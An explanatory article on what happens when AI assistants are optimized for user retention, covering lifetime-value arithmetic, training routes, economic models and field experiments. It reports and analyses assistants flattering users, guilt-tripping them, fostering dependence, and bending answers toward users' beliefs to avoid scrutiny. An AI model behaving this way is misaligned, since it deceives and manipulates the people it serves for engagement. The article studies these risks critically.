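# What happens when AI assistants are optimized for long-term user retention

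## Retention, churn and lifetime value, and how they reach an AI assistant

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer questions, write text and code, and hold conversations. They run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. More than a billion people now use them, whether for work or for advice about a marriage or a diagnosis. The companies that make them sell monthly subscriptions, and OpenAI also sells advertising. Both kinds of income depend on people coming back, so the companies closely track whether they do.

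Engineers can also use that number to choose between versions of a model or to train one, so it can shape the assistant itself. Critics fear this will produce assistants that flatter people, pressure them or become hard to give up. Others argue that few people keep paying for years for something that does not help them, so a company that looks far enough ahead will end up rewarding usefulness.

**Retention** is the share of users who come back after a stated time. Companies use "day-7 retention" to mean either the share who return on day 7 or the share who return at least once within 7 days. If 1,000 people sign up on 1 March, 300 of them open the app on 8 March, and 450 open it at least once between 2 and 8 March, day-7 retention is 30% by the first definition and 45% by the second. **Churn** is the share of users or subscribers who leave in a given period, which is one minus retention for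 that period.

**Engagement** is how much people use a product, measured by messages, minutes or session length. It can easily differ from retention. Someone who asks one tax question every month for three years has high retention but hardly any engagement, while someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day and deletes it after a week has high engagement but low retention.

### What a returning customer is worth

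A customer's lifetime value is the total margin a company expects to earn before that customer leaves. Suppose each subscriber brings in a constant margin m per month (the fee minus the cost of serving them) and a constant fraction r of subscribers stays from each month to the next. The first month brings m. The second brings mr on average, since only a fraction r is still there, the third brings mr², and so on:

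V = m + mr + mr² + mr³ + …

Everything after the first term is r times the whole series, so V = m + rV, which gives

V = m / (1 − r).

A subscriber's lifetime value is the monthly margin divided by monthly churn. With a margin of $10 and churn of 10%, a subscriber is worth $100. Cutting churn to 5% raises that to $200. Doubling the margin would add as much, but customers would notice. The incentive to reduce churn also grows as churn falls, because going from 10% to 9% adds about $11 per subscriber, while going from 5% to 4% adds $50.

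Real churn is not constant, because newcomers leave faster than people who have stayed a year. The formula also ignores discounting, which treats money in three years as worth less than money now. Correcting for these does not change the direction of the incentive. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, counting business plans, among about 1.2 billion weekly users. At that size, one percentage point of monthly churn is a million subscribers a month.

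Under a flat fee, each message adds computing costs but no revenue, so more engagement lowers m, while more retention raises V. From a narrowly commercial point of view, the ideal flat-fee customer pays every month and rarely uses the assistant. With advertising or pay-per-use pricing, however, extra use also brings in extra revenue.

The formula has no term for why people stay. Better answers raise r, but so does a hard-to-find cancellation button. Retention is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. If that goal is user welfare, it has to be measured separately from product use, with measures such as symptoms, loneliness, learning, or what people conclude when they think it over.

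Most of the worry concerns a few ways of raising r that lower welfare or leave it flat. One is **sycophancy**, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests support. For example, an assistant might call a business plan brilliant when the plan loses money on every sale. Anthropic has tried to measure sycophancy in its own product with an automatic classifier that checked, among other things, whether Claude would push back and whether its praise matched the merit of the idea. According to results quoted in Willison (2026), 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance contained sycophantic behavior, but the rate was 25% for those about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Users can't easily check the answers they get on either subject.

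**Manipulation** means using guilt, deception or pressure to influence a user in a way they would reject if they understood it. For example, a companion chatbot manipulates a user when it answers "good night" by complaining about being abandoned.

**Dependence** is continued use that the user would rather reduce, or that erodes the skills or relationships needed to do without the assistant. A student who can no longer start an essay alone, and wishes they could, is dependent. Frequent use alone does not show dependence, as when a blind person has an assistant read labels aloud twenty times a day. In the constitution that guides Claude's training, Anthropic similarly treats reliance as a problem when the person wants to build the ability themselves, or when Claude can reasonably infer that the reliance is not in their interest.

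### Two meanings of "long-term"

People who argue about "optimizing for long-term retention" often mean different things by it. The **measurement horizon** is how long after a change someone measures its effect on users, from minutes to years. The **planning horizon** is how many future conversation turns or visits count toward a reply's score in training.

The planning horizon and the measurement horizon vary independently. A company might train a model only on which single reply people prefer, then check thirty days later whether users of the new model came back more. Its planning horizon is one turn, and its measurement horizon is a month. Or it might train a model to steer a twenty-turn conversation toward a good rating at the end, and never look at what happened the next day.

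Lengthening the measurement horizon has a different effect from lengthening the planning horizon. A longer measurement horizon gives slow effects time to appear, such as a user getting fed up with flattery in week five. A longer planning horizon lets the method find replies that score worse at first but better later. Such a reply might make the user practise a skill, or it might withhold half an answer so that they return for the rest.

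Most assistants are first trained on short-term judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare candidate replies, and training then makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper given at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that these single-session labels favor whatever feels supportive in the moment, while the outcomes that matter (less regret, progress toward a goal) show up days or weeks later. Training on those later outcomes is difficult, the paper explains, because if a user's life improves in March, it is hard to tell which of February's four hundred replies helped. Over longer periods the signal gets sparser and noisier, and training drifts toward whatever signal is plentiful. The paper also counts retention targets among the pressures that reinforce the short-term focus.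 This claim is less secure, since a retention target measured over a year is not short-term in the way a thumbs-up is.

### Four routes from return rates to replies

**Choosing which version to release.** A team can evaluate a changed model with an A/B test, in which randomly chosen live users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. If the new version does well, everyone gets it. If the team uses return rates to help decide, a long series of these tests optimizes for retention, much as breeding selects for a trait, even though no model was trained to increase it.

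As a made-up example, suppose each proposed change shifts the monthly return rate by a random amount, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and the company ships only the changes that raise it. The average gain per proposal is then about 0.4 standard deviations, or 0.08 points. After fifty proposals the return rate is about four points higher, even if all of them were meant to fix something else.

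Selecting changes for retention also shifts traits that nobody measures. Suppose the effect of a change on flattery has a correlation of just 0.3 with its effect on retention. Flattery then rises by an average of 0.12 standard deviations per proposal, and after fifty proposals it has risen by six times the typical effect of a single change. The same arithmetic applies to accuracy and anything else that brings people back, so whether A/B testing makes assistants better or worse depends on these correlations, which only experiments can measure.

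A/B testing releases is fairly close to training. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, with a reward of either 0 or 1, successful attempts change the model and failed ones leave it alone. An A/B gate does the same with whole releases. It is a weaker form of optimization, because each test yields at most one bit of information, ship or don't ship, and real tests are noisy, so the drift is slower than in the toy example. The effect grows with the number of tests. In September 2025 OpenAI bought Statsig, a company that makes software for running A/B tests, which suggests that it planned to run at least as many as before. A favorable A/B test had contributed to its release that April of a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

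A company can score candidate replies with a reward model, which is a model trained to predict a desired signal. The company labels each reply in its logged conversations with what the user did next, such as sending another message or coming back the following day, and trains the reward model to predict that label. When a user writes, the assistant drafts several replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The language model stays unchanged, but selection happens at every message instead of once per release. With four candidates whose scores are normally distributed, the highest score is on average about one standard deviation above the assistant's mean score. The companion app Chai has run this method on live users.

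**Searching over system prompts.** A system prompt is the set of instructions a company puts before every conversation. A team, or another language model, writes many variants. The team tests each one on a group of real or simulated users, records how many return, and uses the best variants as the starting point for the next round. This method is cheap, and its result is readable. Anyone with access to the winning prompt can see whether it tells the assistant to end each reply with a question, although an instruction to be "warm" is harder to judge by reading.

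**Reinforcement learning** updates the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. The model produces replies, each reply or conversation receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded replies more likely. The reward can be an actual return visit or, because return visits are few and take time to happen, a reward model's prediction of one.

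In this route, an engineer chooses the planning horizon. The usual method adds up future rewards, multiplying a reward k turns ahead by γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the immediate reaction counts. At γ = 0.95, the weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, so the method looks roughly twenty turns ahead. The formula is the same as for lifetime value, with γ in place of r. Of the four routes, this one can change behavior the most, and its results are the hardest to inspect because what the model has learned isn't written down as text.

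Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support, has also undergone live tests. Most of the public evidence about the largest general assistants is what their makers choose to disclose.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they measure

The fullest statement is OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). OpenAI writes there that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But OpenAI also pays attention to "whether you return daily, weekly, or monthly", which it says shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

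OpenAI therefore sets engagement aside but keeps retention. Its justification assumes that people come back because the assistant is useful, which is the point in dispute. The post gives some reason to doubt this. In it, OpenAI concedes that an update earlier that year was too agreeable and that 4o had in rare cases failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI also promises better measures of long-term usefulness and introduces reminders to take a break during long sessions.

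According to the post, people will "decide to subscribe for the long haul" if ChatGPT really helps them. This is the lifetime-value formula in friendlier words. The argument is fair as far as it goes, because a subscriber who finds after four months that the advice was bad can leave.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced ads for the free tier and the $8-a-month Go plan, but not for Plus or higher tiers. It promised that ads would not influence answers and said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." That pledge covers engagement but does not mention return rates, which OpenAI had said five months earlier that it tracks. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains its published rules for model behavior, describes a commitment to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".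 This wording leaves beneficial time on site as a legitimate aim, so someone has to decide which time is beneficial.

How advertisers pay affects how much OpenAI earns from a visit. They can buy views, clicks or conversions, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026 most campaigns bid per click or per outcome. Under this system, a long conversation about loneliness earns little, and less than a short visit to choose a mattress. OpenAI's launch rules also kept ads away from mental health altogether. OpenAI therefore has an incentive to get people to come back often and bring their shopping decisions with them, which is closer to optimizing for retention than for time spent.

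Ad revenue is still a modest incentive per user. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports the $3 billion rate for the days after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays. Spread over 1.2 billion weekly users, even that peak rate is only about $2.50 per user a year, compared with $96 for a year of Go. A free user who comes back is probably worth more to OpenAI as a future subscriber than as an audience for ads.

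OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported no impact on "consumer trust metrics" and low rates of ad dismissal. The August post says that measures of trust, relevance and overall experience stayed strong as the ads spread, but does not define those measures. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* highlights daily and weekly active users, both at record highs. Those counts mix retention with new sign-ups, so they can rise while existing users leave. OpenAI does not state in its posts on optimization and advertising how much weight it gives return rates when choosing between two versions of a model.

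OpenAI treats users' return as evidence of usefulness, but Anthropic considers it a form of engagement and distrusts it. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, from February 2026, explains that Claude will carry no ads because they would create an incentive to optimize for the time people spend and "how often they return", neither of which is necessarily aligned with being helpful. It adds that the most useful conversation might be a short one that leads to no further conversation.

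But Anthropic sells subscriptions too, and m/(1 − r) applies to them with or without ads. Its mix of customers weakens the incentive to optimize for user retention. Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies, reports that about 11,900 large customers supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. The other 40 million or so supplied 26%, or roughly $230 each. Sacra also gives a "net revenue retention" of about 900%, which compares what existing customers spend now with what the same customers spent a year earlier. Unlike the share of users who return, this figure can exceed 100%, because spending can grow.

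In its constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to for the good it does them and not out of compulsion. A return rate can't show whether Claude meets this standard, because it counts both kinds of return the same way. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes a dashboard that comes closer to measuring the difference. The dashboard shows people when and for what they have used Claude over the past one to twelve months, lets them set quiet hours or break reminders, and leaves them to decide whether the pattern fits their goals. The reminders are easy to dismiss, and only people who look for the page in their settings will see any of this.

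## Theory: which behaviours a reward for returning users favours

A simple model of the decision to come back has four terms. A user returns to an assistant when

v + h + c > a

where v is the value the user expects from another visit, h is habit, c is the cost of leaving, and a is the value of the best alternative. The cost of leaving includes cancelling, and explaining one's circumstances all over again to a rival product. The alternative might be that rival, a friend, a textbook or doing the work unaided.

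Raising v, h or c by one point has the same effect on the return rate as lowering a by one point. A process that rewards return visits will therefore tend to change whichever of the four is easiest to change.

Only v has much to do with user welfare, and flattery can temporarily inflate even v, because v is an expectation. The worst possibility is lowering a. Someone who has drifted away from friends, or can no longer write a letter alone, has a worse alternative than before and so comes back more often, which raises the return rate just as a better product would.

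A reward for returning users may favour improving quality over adding flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make economic decisions, some after consulting a chatbot, and asked whether they would want the same chatbot for a later task. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised the share who did by about 5.6 percentage points, while telling the chatbot to be more sycophantic lowered it by 1.5 points. But training a new model costs far more than adding a line to a system prompt that asks for more flattery, so cheap changes become more attractive when rival models are about equally good.

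### Three assistants compared

Suppose a company can release one of three assistants. A useful one keeps 80% of its users each week. A flattering one keeps 95% for the first two weekly transitions, then 65% as users tire of it. A dependence-forming one keeps 80% for two transitions, while the habit develops, and 90% after that. Counting the week of sign-up, the expected number of active weeks per user is:

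- useful: 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.0
- flattering: 1 + 0.95 + 0.95²/(1 − 0.65) ≈ 4.5
- dependence-forming: 1 + 0.8 + 0.8²/(1 − 0.9) = 8.2

| Assistant | Still active after 1 week | After 4 weeks | After 12 weeks | Expected active weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 80% | 41% | 7% | 5.0 |
| Flattering | 95% | 38% | 1% | 4.5 |
| Dependence-forming | 80% | 52% | 22% | 8.2 |

In a one-week test, flattery beats usefulness by 15 points. By four weeks, it has fallen slightly behind. If the company adds up active weeks instead of counting the users who remain, the useful assistant doesn't overtake the flattering one until week ten. On a lifetime measure, flattery loses and dependence wins by a wide margin.

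The useful assistant and the dependence-forming one tie at measurement horizons of up to two weeks, and the useful one is behind at every longer horizon. Discounting later weeks doesn't change the order.

The example assumes that everyone using a given version has the same chance of staying, that nobody who leaves comes back, that every active week is worth the same, and that all three assistants attract equally many sign-ups. A small change in retention would also reverse the result for flattery. If 71% of the tired users stayed each week instead of 65%, flattery would beat usefulness over a lifetime as well.

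Some users do tire of sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many ChatGPT users found it irritating rather than harmful, and one of them wanted to scream, "Just answer the damn question directly." But only users who notice sycophancy complain about it, so these complaints are weak evidence of how quickly the average user tires of it.

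A useful assistant would win the lifetime comparison if it kept 88% of its users each week instead of 80%. It might manage this by getting better as it learns about a user's work, or by being good at so many things that people keep finding new uses for it. The useful assistant would also win if dependent users came to resent the product and more than 20% of them left each week.

Which behaviours the reward favours therefore depends largely on whether heavy use today makes people more or less inclined to return. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a recommender whose users lose interest with extended consumption. In such a model, a company with a long horizon benefits from encouraging users to take breaks. If heavy use instead builds a habit, the same company benefits from keeping them on for longer.

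### Users with inconsistent preferences

In the return model, the user has one set of wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, instead model the user as two selves. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, while a thoughtful self judges whether the time is well spent and decides whether to open the app. They study feeds of posts and videos, but an assistant that ends each reply with a tempting follow-up question fits their model fairly well.

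After each item, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability q. Items are worth b on average while it does, and nothing afterwards. The same time spent elsewhere is worth W. With probability p, an item hooks the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one whether or not the thoughtful self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after the quality that makes people finish a bowl of crisps. For anyone who visits at all,

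expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (b − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the left-hand term covers the part of the session the user wanted, and the right-hand term covers the overstay.

If b = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, a session with no moreishness (p = 0) lasts two items on average and gives the user a net benefit of 4. At p = 0.5, it lasts three items and the benefit is 3. At p = 0.8, it lasts six items and the benefit is zero. Beyond that point the thoughtful self stays away, and use drops from six items to none. A company that kept raising p would see engagement triple, and then its most engaged users would delete the app. When only moreishness varies, the session length that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero net benefit.

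In this model, return visits are a much better target than session length, because the thoughtful self decides whether to visit. If people differ in W, the value of their time elsewhere, the benefit formula implies that those with W below b(1 − p)/(1 − pq) will visit. With b = 3 and q = 0.5, this cutoff falls from 3 to 2 to 1 as p rises from 0 to 0.5 to 0.8. A company that could change only p and wanted the most visitors would set p to zero, which is also best for the users. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly suggest comparing session length with the number of users, since long sessions among a shrinking group are a sign of junk food. This is about the best theoretical support for OpenAI's practice of tracking returns and disregarding time spent.

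But the argument assumes that the thoughtful self decides whether to open the app and knows what to expect from it. A well-timed notification can get the impulsive self to open the app before the thoughtful self has decided. Kleinberg and colleagues treat videos embedded in other apps in much the same way.

The model also leaves out habit formation. As the paper notes, formal models of addiction let past consumption change what a person gets from using and from abstaining. If heavy use lowered W, people would return more because staying away had become worse for them, and a reward based on the number of visitors would favour an assistant that harmed them in this way.

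### Incentives to change the user

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models users whose state of mind can change, including through the AI system's actions. The reward for each action depends on the user's state of mind at the time. In one example, Bob does not want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories, so the system gets a reward of −100 for showing him the first one. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system then gets +100 for each further one. A system that plans one step ahead shows him none. Over two steps the rewards would add up to zero, and a system that plans three or more steps ahead turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

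More generally, suppose a system loses C in reward by changing the user, and afterwards gets g more reward per step than it ever could with the unchanged user. The change increases total reward if the planning horizon is longer than roughly C/g steps, so a long enough horizon favours the change however large C is. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for finite, deterministic settings where the user has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. The theorem covers good changes as well as bad ones, since a tutor who gets a pupil to enjoy algebra has also changed what the pupil rewards.

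A longer horizon can also remove bad incentives. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead always shows it, while one that looks further ahead stops. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, and Google's study of how search ads affect later clicking also suggests that looking further ahead can help. The horizon also limits which forms of influence a system can learn, because a method that counts only one step cannot discover a form that takes ten. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes every incentive to influence people.

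In the three-assistant example, flattery works like clickbait and dependence works like Bob's conversion. The harm from flattery eventually lowers the reward, because users who get sick of praise leave. Users who have lost the confidence to decide anything alone keep coming back, so the harm from dependence doesn't lower it.

Keeping the planning horizon at a single turn does not always stop learners from giving up immediate reward for later reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that it can fail to do so when something outside the learner selects among learners. In their game, a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next step. Learners that count only the immediate reward should refuse to cooperate, and on their own they did refuse. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop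 that repeatedly replaced the worst fifth of a population of learners with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners now often cooperated, although none of them had planned ahead, because the loop copied those that were already benefiting from earlier cooperation.

They also simulated a news recommender in which each recommendation changes readers' interests and their loyalty to the site. The outer loop improved the recommender's predictions faster, but it also shifted readers' interests further and changed the mix of readers sooner. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. They built these effects into the simulation, so the experiment shows how far selection can amplify them, not how common they are.

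Choosing chatbot releases by A/B test has a similar structure, even when each version has learned only from single replies. Krueger and colleagues did not study this case, and A/B tests select more weakly than their outer loop did, so the effect should be smaller. As a remedy, they proposed rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from what it had done to its own users. This worked in the simple games but not in the news simulation. It would also be hard to use in a retention test, which has to keep each user on one version for weeks because otherwise nobody could tell which version brought the user back.

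### When success ends the need

So far, a departing user has always been bad news. In therapy or tutoring, a user may leave because the product worked.

Two hypothetical chatbots serve people with insomnia. The first is soothing but cures nobody, and it loses 10% of its users each week, so the average user stays ten weeks. The second cures 20% of its users each week, and they leave. It also loses 10% of the rest, so it keeps 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% each week and the average user stays 3.6 weeks. About 71% of its users leave cured, yet it scores roughly a third as well as the first on expected active weeks. Even if users left only when cured, the average stay would be only five weeks.

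Referrals or return visits could close the gap. Assuming the useless chatbot gets no referrals, each cured user would have to bring in 0.9 new users on average, or come back with a new problem that often, to match ten weeks per original sign-up. That is a high rate for insomnia, and probably even harder to reach for problems people would rather not mention to friends.

The same incentive can appear without a cure or an impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximizes engagement is worse for users than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer while giving less value per item. They illustrate the second case with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Similarly, a tutor that spreads a ten-minute explanation over four evenings gets three extra return visits. Anderson and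 colleagues write that retention targets for language models reward continued interaction even when less of it would be better for the user.

A reward for returning users discourages solving their problems, but less so for a general assistant, because its users have other reasons to return. Someone who has recovered from insomnia still has taxes to file, and good help with the insomnia gives them more reason to ask about the taxes. The pressure is greatest on single-purpose products for people in trouble. Churn includes both users who left because they recovered and users who left because they disliked the product, and the makers can't tell them apart without asking.

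### Whether competition and reputation are enough

One economic objection is that a harmful product won't keep its customers for long, because rivals will offer something better and people will hear about it.

In the three-assistant example, a bad reputation would hurt an assistant by reducing its sign-ups. The dependence-forming assistant gets 8.2 active weeks from each sign-up and the useful one gets 5.0, so the dependence-forming assistant's sign-ups would have to fall by 39% before the useful one had more active weeks in total. That could happen, but people would first have to notice the harm and trace it to the product, which is difficult when the harm is a slow loss of confidence or companionship.

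Some evidence supports the reply in the case of flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (0.03 points). The researchers also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. Ordinary sycophancy was also less damaging than most experts had predicted. The standard chatbot favored whatever people were already inclined to do, but it still brought the choices of people with opposite inclinations closer together.

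This support is weaker than it looks. All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already give close to the amount of validation users like best. If so, competition has delivered what people enjoy, which could still be more than is good for them. The participants were also choosing a chatbot for another task in the same study, mostly on matters like investments and public goods. The study did not track whether participants came back the following week.

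Personal advice may be different. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13% higher after sycophantic replies, though the study measured stated intentions, not return visits. The two results are compatible, because people may prefer some flattery to none without wanting more than they already get. Adding alternatives may not help much either, since *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that offering people neutral, challenging and sycophantic assistants did not reduce their preference for the sycophantic one.

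Reputation has a further weakness, which Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model mathematically in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*. A company advertises how reliable its assistant is, but users cannot tell whether it is that reliable on their own subject. They leave once the evidence convinces them that it isn't. To keep them as long as possible, the company wants each answer to look like one from an assistant as reliable as advertised. Cheng and Reshidi prove that honesty is never the company's best policy, however users check the answers, even though the company gains nothing from agreement in itself.

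A well-informed source departs further from what the user already thought than an honest but poorly informed one, so a weak assistant can seem better informed by exaggerating. In the paper's numerical example, the assistant's honest estimate lies 10 points from the user's belief. If the user never checks, the company does best by reporting a figure 18 points from that belief. The best distance falls to about 12 points if the user checks a quarter of all answers at random, and is still 10.6 if the user checks every answer.

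However, people tend to check answers that surprise them, so a company with something to hide has a reason to give answers close to what the user already believes. In the example, when the chance of a check rises from zero for an unsurprising answer to 25% for a very surprising one, the best policy is to shift about 85% of answers toward the user's belief.

The model assumes that users know the company's reporting policy and update their beliefs as a statistician would, which few do. It also implies that both distortions fade as the assistant's real reliability approaches what the company advertises. A more reliable assistant would therefore reduce the problem, and more modest advertising might too. But the argument undercuts the idea that concern for its reputation is enough to keep a company honest.

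### The users who remain

When dissatisfied users quit, later data no longer includes them. Suppose an assistant with 1,000 users becomes more flattering. Of these users, 600 like the change and rate the product 8 out of 10, while 400 dislike it and rate it 3, for an average of 6.0. If 300 of the 400 then quit, the average in the next survey rises to 7.3, although nobody is happier. The logged conversations now come mostly from people who enjoy flattery, and a reward model trained on those conversations will learn to favour it.

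An A/B test avoids part of this bias if the company counts everyone it assigned at the start, including those who quit. But the people available at the start are those who kept using the previous version. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) shows how this earlier selection can mislead a company even about its future user numbers.

In Ma's model, the same number of new users arrives in each period, and each user leaves with probability (1 − q)(1 − e), where q is the quality of the user's recommendations, between 0 and 1, and e is a hidden trait that makes some users less likely to leave. In the main simulation, half of new users are the kind less likely to leave, but they make up three quarters of existing users because the others leave faster.

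A developer now tries a new algorithm that raises quality from 0.25 to 0.44 for a segment that makes up a quarter of existing users, and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.70 for everyone else. In a one-period test, churn falls from 14.1% to 13.6%, so the change looks like a success. After a full release, the number of users rises for two periods and stays above its old level until the seventh, then settles about 3.5% below where it started. The benefit appears at once because the users who gained had been leaving quickly, while the loss takes longer to show because those who lost out are mostly loyal and leave slowly. An assistant that pleased newcomers but gave long-standing users slightly worse answers could pass a test in the same way.

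Ma also proves that, in the long run of this model, the number of users and the average quality always rise or fall together, so a company cannot end up with more users by making its product worse. The result depends on the model's formula for users leaving, in which quality is the only thing the company can change. If the formula also included habit or the difficulty of leaving, the number of users could grow while quality fell.

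Waiting long enough is also difficult in practice. Under monthly billing, seven periods would be more than half a year. Of the live tests Ma mentions, one measured only the first week, and another, much longer than most, ran for 150 days.

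## Field experiments in which a longer horizon favoured users

Google, Facebook's owner Meta, the music services Pandora and Spotify, and the Chinese video app Kuaishou have all run live tests long enough to see how a change slowly affects their users. The shortest lasted about two months and the longest nine years. In some of them, considering longer-term effects led the company toward something its users liked better, such as fewer or more relevant ads. These tests are the best evidence that a company pursuing its own long-run interest can treat people well. However, none of them involved a chatbot, and nearly all measured only what people did (clicks, visits, hours), not whether they were better off.

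### How Google measured what users learn

Google charges most search advertisers by the click, so showing more ads on a results page usually brings in more money in the short term. But people who keep clicking ads that lead to useless pages learn to ignore the ads. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, call this ads blindness. They use the term sightedness for the opposite, when people learn that the ads are worth looking at.

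An ordinary A/B test can't separate this learning from the immediate effect of a change. If people who see extra ads click less in month three than in month one, they may have learned to ignore ads, or the Christmas season may have ended, or Google may have updated something else. The learned effect is often much smaller than the immediate one, so even a slight shift in the immediate effect can hide it. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang report in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that correcting for such shifts with statistical models proved "basically impossible", so they changed the design of the experiment instead.

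In the simpler design, both groups see the same ads for a period after the test. Google assigned users to the groups at random and now treats them identically, so any remaining difference in clicking must come from what they saw before. The drawback is that Google can't measure this difference until the test is over, which can take months.

Another design gives results while the test is still running. Google shows the new ads to a fixed set of browsers for the whole test, recognizing them by their cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser. Each day it also shows the new ads, for that day only, to a fresh random set from a large pool that normally sees the old ads. On day 60, both sets see the new ads, but only the fixed set has been seeing them for two months. If the fixed set clicks on 2.7% of ads and the fresh set on 3.0% (made-up figures), two months of exposure have reduced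 people's willingness to click by 10%.

Google followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. Each time, clicking drifted toward a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and one learning rate fitted all ten curves reasonably well. If L is the eventual change in clicking, the change after t days is therefore about

L(1 − e^(−kt))

with the same k each time. Once k is known, a company can estimate L before users have finished learning. If half the learning took 60 days, for example, a 90-day test would capture about 65% of it, and the eventual effect would be roughly one and a half times the measured one.

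Each study still took about three months, which is too slow for everyday decisions. Google used the finished studies to build a model that predicts the learned effect from two things it can measure quickly, the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they link to. Combining that prediction with the immediate change in revenue gives an estimate of long-run revenue. Suppose showing more ads raises revenue by 4% immediately but eventually makes people 6% less willing to click. Long-run revenue is then 1.04 × 0.94, or about 98% of what it was. A company that relied on the immediate figure would make this change and lose revenue in the long run.

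The model was based on few examples because each one required a three-month experiment, and Hohnhold and colleagues found changes to the page's appearance much harder to predict than changes to the ads. The model still affected what people saw. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. On smartphones, where the learned effects were strong, Google cut the ad load by about half over two years, which the team reports was good for both the user experience and the business.

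People whose browsers keep cookies for months may differ from other users, which could bias the results. The team checked for this in several ways, including whether larger changes produced larger effects. The learned effect also varied with the quality of the ads, which they argue would be unlikely if it were only a quirk of long-lived cookies.

Google inferred from the quality of the ads and from how people clicked that users were better off. This inference is fairly safe, because hardly anyone wants irrelevant ads. But people responded to bad ads by not clicking, which cost Google money even if they kept using its search engine. By contrast, until a subscriber cancels, an assistant's maker loses no revenue if that subscriber learns to skip over the assistant's flattery.

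### Fewer notifications

According to Meta, Facebook spent a year testing the effect of sending a group of users fewer notifications. Their use of the app fell at first, then recovered and rose above that of the control group. If Facebook had stopped after the initial drop, it would have concluded that cutting notifications loses users. Perhaps people paid more attention to the notifications that remained, but usage figures can't confirm that or show whether anyone's life improved.

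Meta has described a related change on Instagram, which sends people a daily digest of new stories. The old system sent it to those most likely to click, and many of them were heavy users who would have seen the stories anyway. Meta ran an experiment that dropped each eligible notification with a probability of 50%, and used the results to train a model that predicts

P(active if sent) − P(active if withheld)

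for each user. Instagram then sent only the notifications with the largest predicted difference. It sent far fewer of them, with no decline in engagement.

Meta describes the result as a better experience, but it measured activity. The rule skips people who would open Instagram anyway and selects those whom a notification is most likely to bring back, who may include people trying to use it less. Facebook also uses activity to estimate what people want. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists a prediction of how likely someone is to want a given notification, based on signals that include how often they clicked on that type before and how long ago they last used Facebook.

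### Advertising on Pandora

Pandora, an American internet radio service, tested different amounts of advertising for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analyze the results for nearly 35 million listeners. Pandora randomly assigned some of them to nine groups, one for each combination of three, four or six ad breaks an hour and an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. A larger control group got the usual service. Everyone stayed in the same group throughout, and new listeners joined the groups as they signed up.

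Pandora changed the ads only in its mobile apps, and advertisers did not fill every slot, so the heaviest group actually heard about 5.0 ads an hour and the lightest about 2.7. Each extra ad per hour reduced listening in the final month by 2.1% and the number of days with any listening by 1.9%.

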